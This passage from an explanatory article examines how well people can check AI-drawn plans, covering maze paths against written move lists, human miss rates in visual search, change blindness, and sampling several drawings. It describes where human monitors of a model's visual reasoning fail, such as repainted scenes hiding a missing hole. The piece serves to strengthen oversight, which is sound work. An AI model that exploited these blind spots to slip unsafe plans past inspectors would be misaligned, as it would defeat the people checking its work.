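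The drawing and the written moves also agreed less reliably on larger lakes. On 7×7 and 8×8 maps, sizes absent from training, the drawn path was a shortest route on 99 and 96 of 100 maps, while the written moves reached the gift on only 94 and 69. In 29 of the 37 failures, the drawing was correct and the list was missing one move. Most of the missing moves came from long runs of the same move, which are tedious to count by eye. Losing one move can make the plan fail. For example, if Down, Down, Right, Right loses a Down, the elf walks into the hole. If a person has checked the drawing but not the list, it would be safer to have a program read the moves from the drawing than to execute the list.

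### Limits of looking

Plans quickly become too large to check by eye as they get longer. The four pictures of the example plan contain 36 cells, while a ten-move plan on a 6×6 lake contains 360. Most of those cells will be correct, which makes the errors easier to miss. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when a target appears in at most one trial in ten. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most such misses to lapses of attention. The best planner in *Visual Planning* breaks a rule in only about 3% of its FrozenLake plans.

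A small lake is simpler than many search displays, so the miss rate may be lower. It would still make sense to mix in some plans with known errors and tell inspectors how they did. Of the seven measures tested in one set of earlier search experiments, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, though they also increased false alarms.

Small changes in detailed scenes are hard to see even when people know that something has changed. *Detecting multiple simultaneous and sequential feature changes* describes experiments that alternate two versions of a scene with a blank screen between them. People often need ten seconds or more to find the difference, because the blank hides the sudden change that would otherwise attract their attention. At ten seconds per picture, checking a forty-picture maze would take nearly seven minutes. An inspector could instead line up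 each picture with the original map and switch between them without a blank. This should work well for clean drawings, but if the model has slightly repainted every patch of ice, the whole lake will flicker and the missing hole may not stand out.

The model usually doesn't draw the alternatives it rejected. Asking for several drawings of the same plan can help a little. *Sketch, Don't Paint* found that ThinkMorph's wrong paths varied from one attempt to the next, while its correct ones tended to agree. It also found that rough drawings made in eight denoising steps were as consistent about the route as finished ones, so extra attempts can take little compute. On the example lake, though, attempts could differ because there are two safe routes, or agree on an unsafe one because the model erases the same hole each time.

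In many real scenes, nobody knows what the correct picture would be. Suppose a robot plans to lift a box from a table and draws how the table will look afterwards. An inspector can check that the table has not moved, but if the drawing shows a glass where the box used to be, the original photograph can't confirm that the glass was there. A simulation provides a second picture to compare with the planner's, but it may not show every change. In the simulator that Gauthier and colleagues built, slicing a pepper changes the text record of the scene but leaves the pepper on the screen whole, so a person watching the video could reject a plan that had worked.
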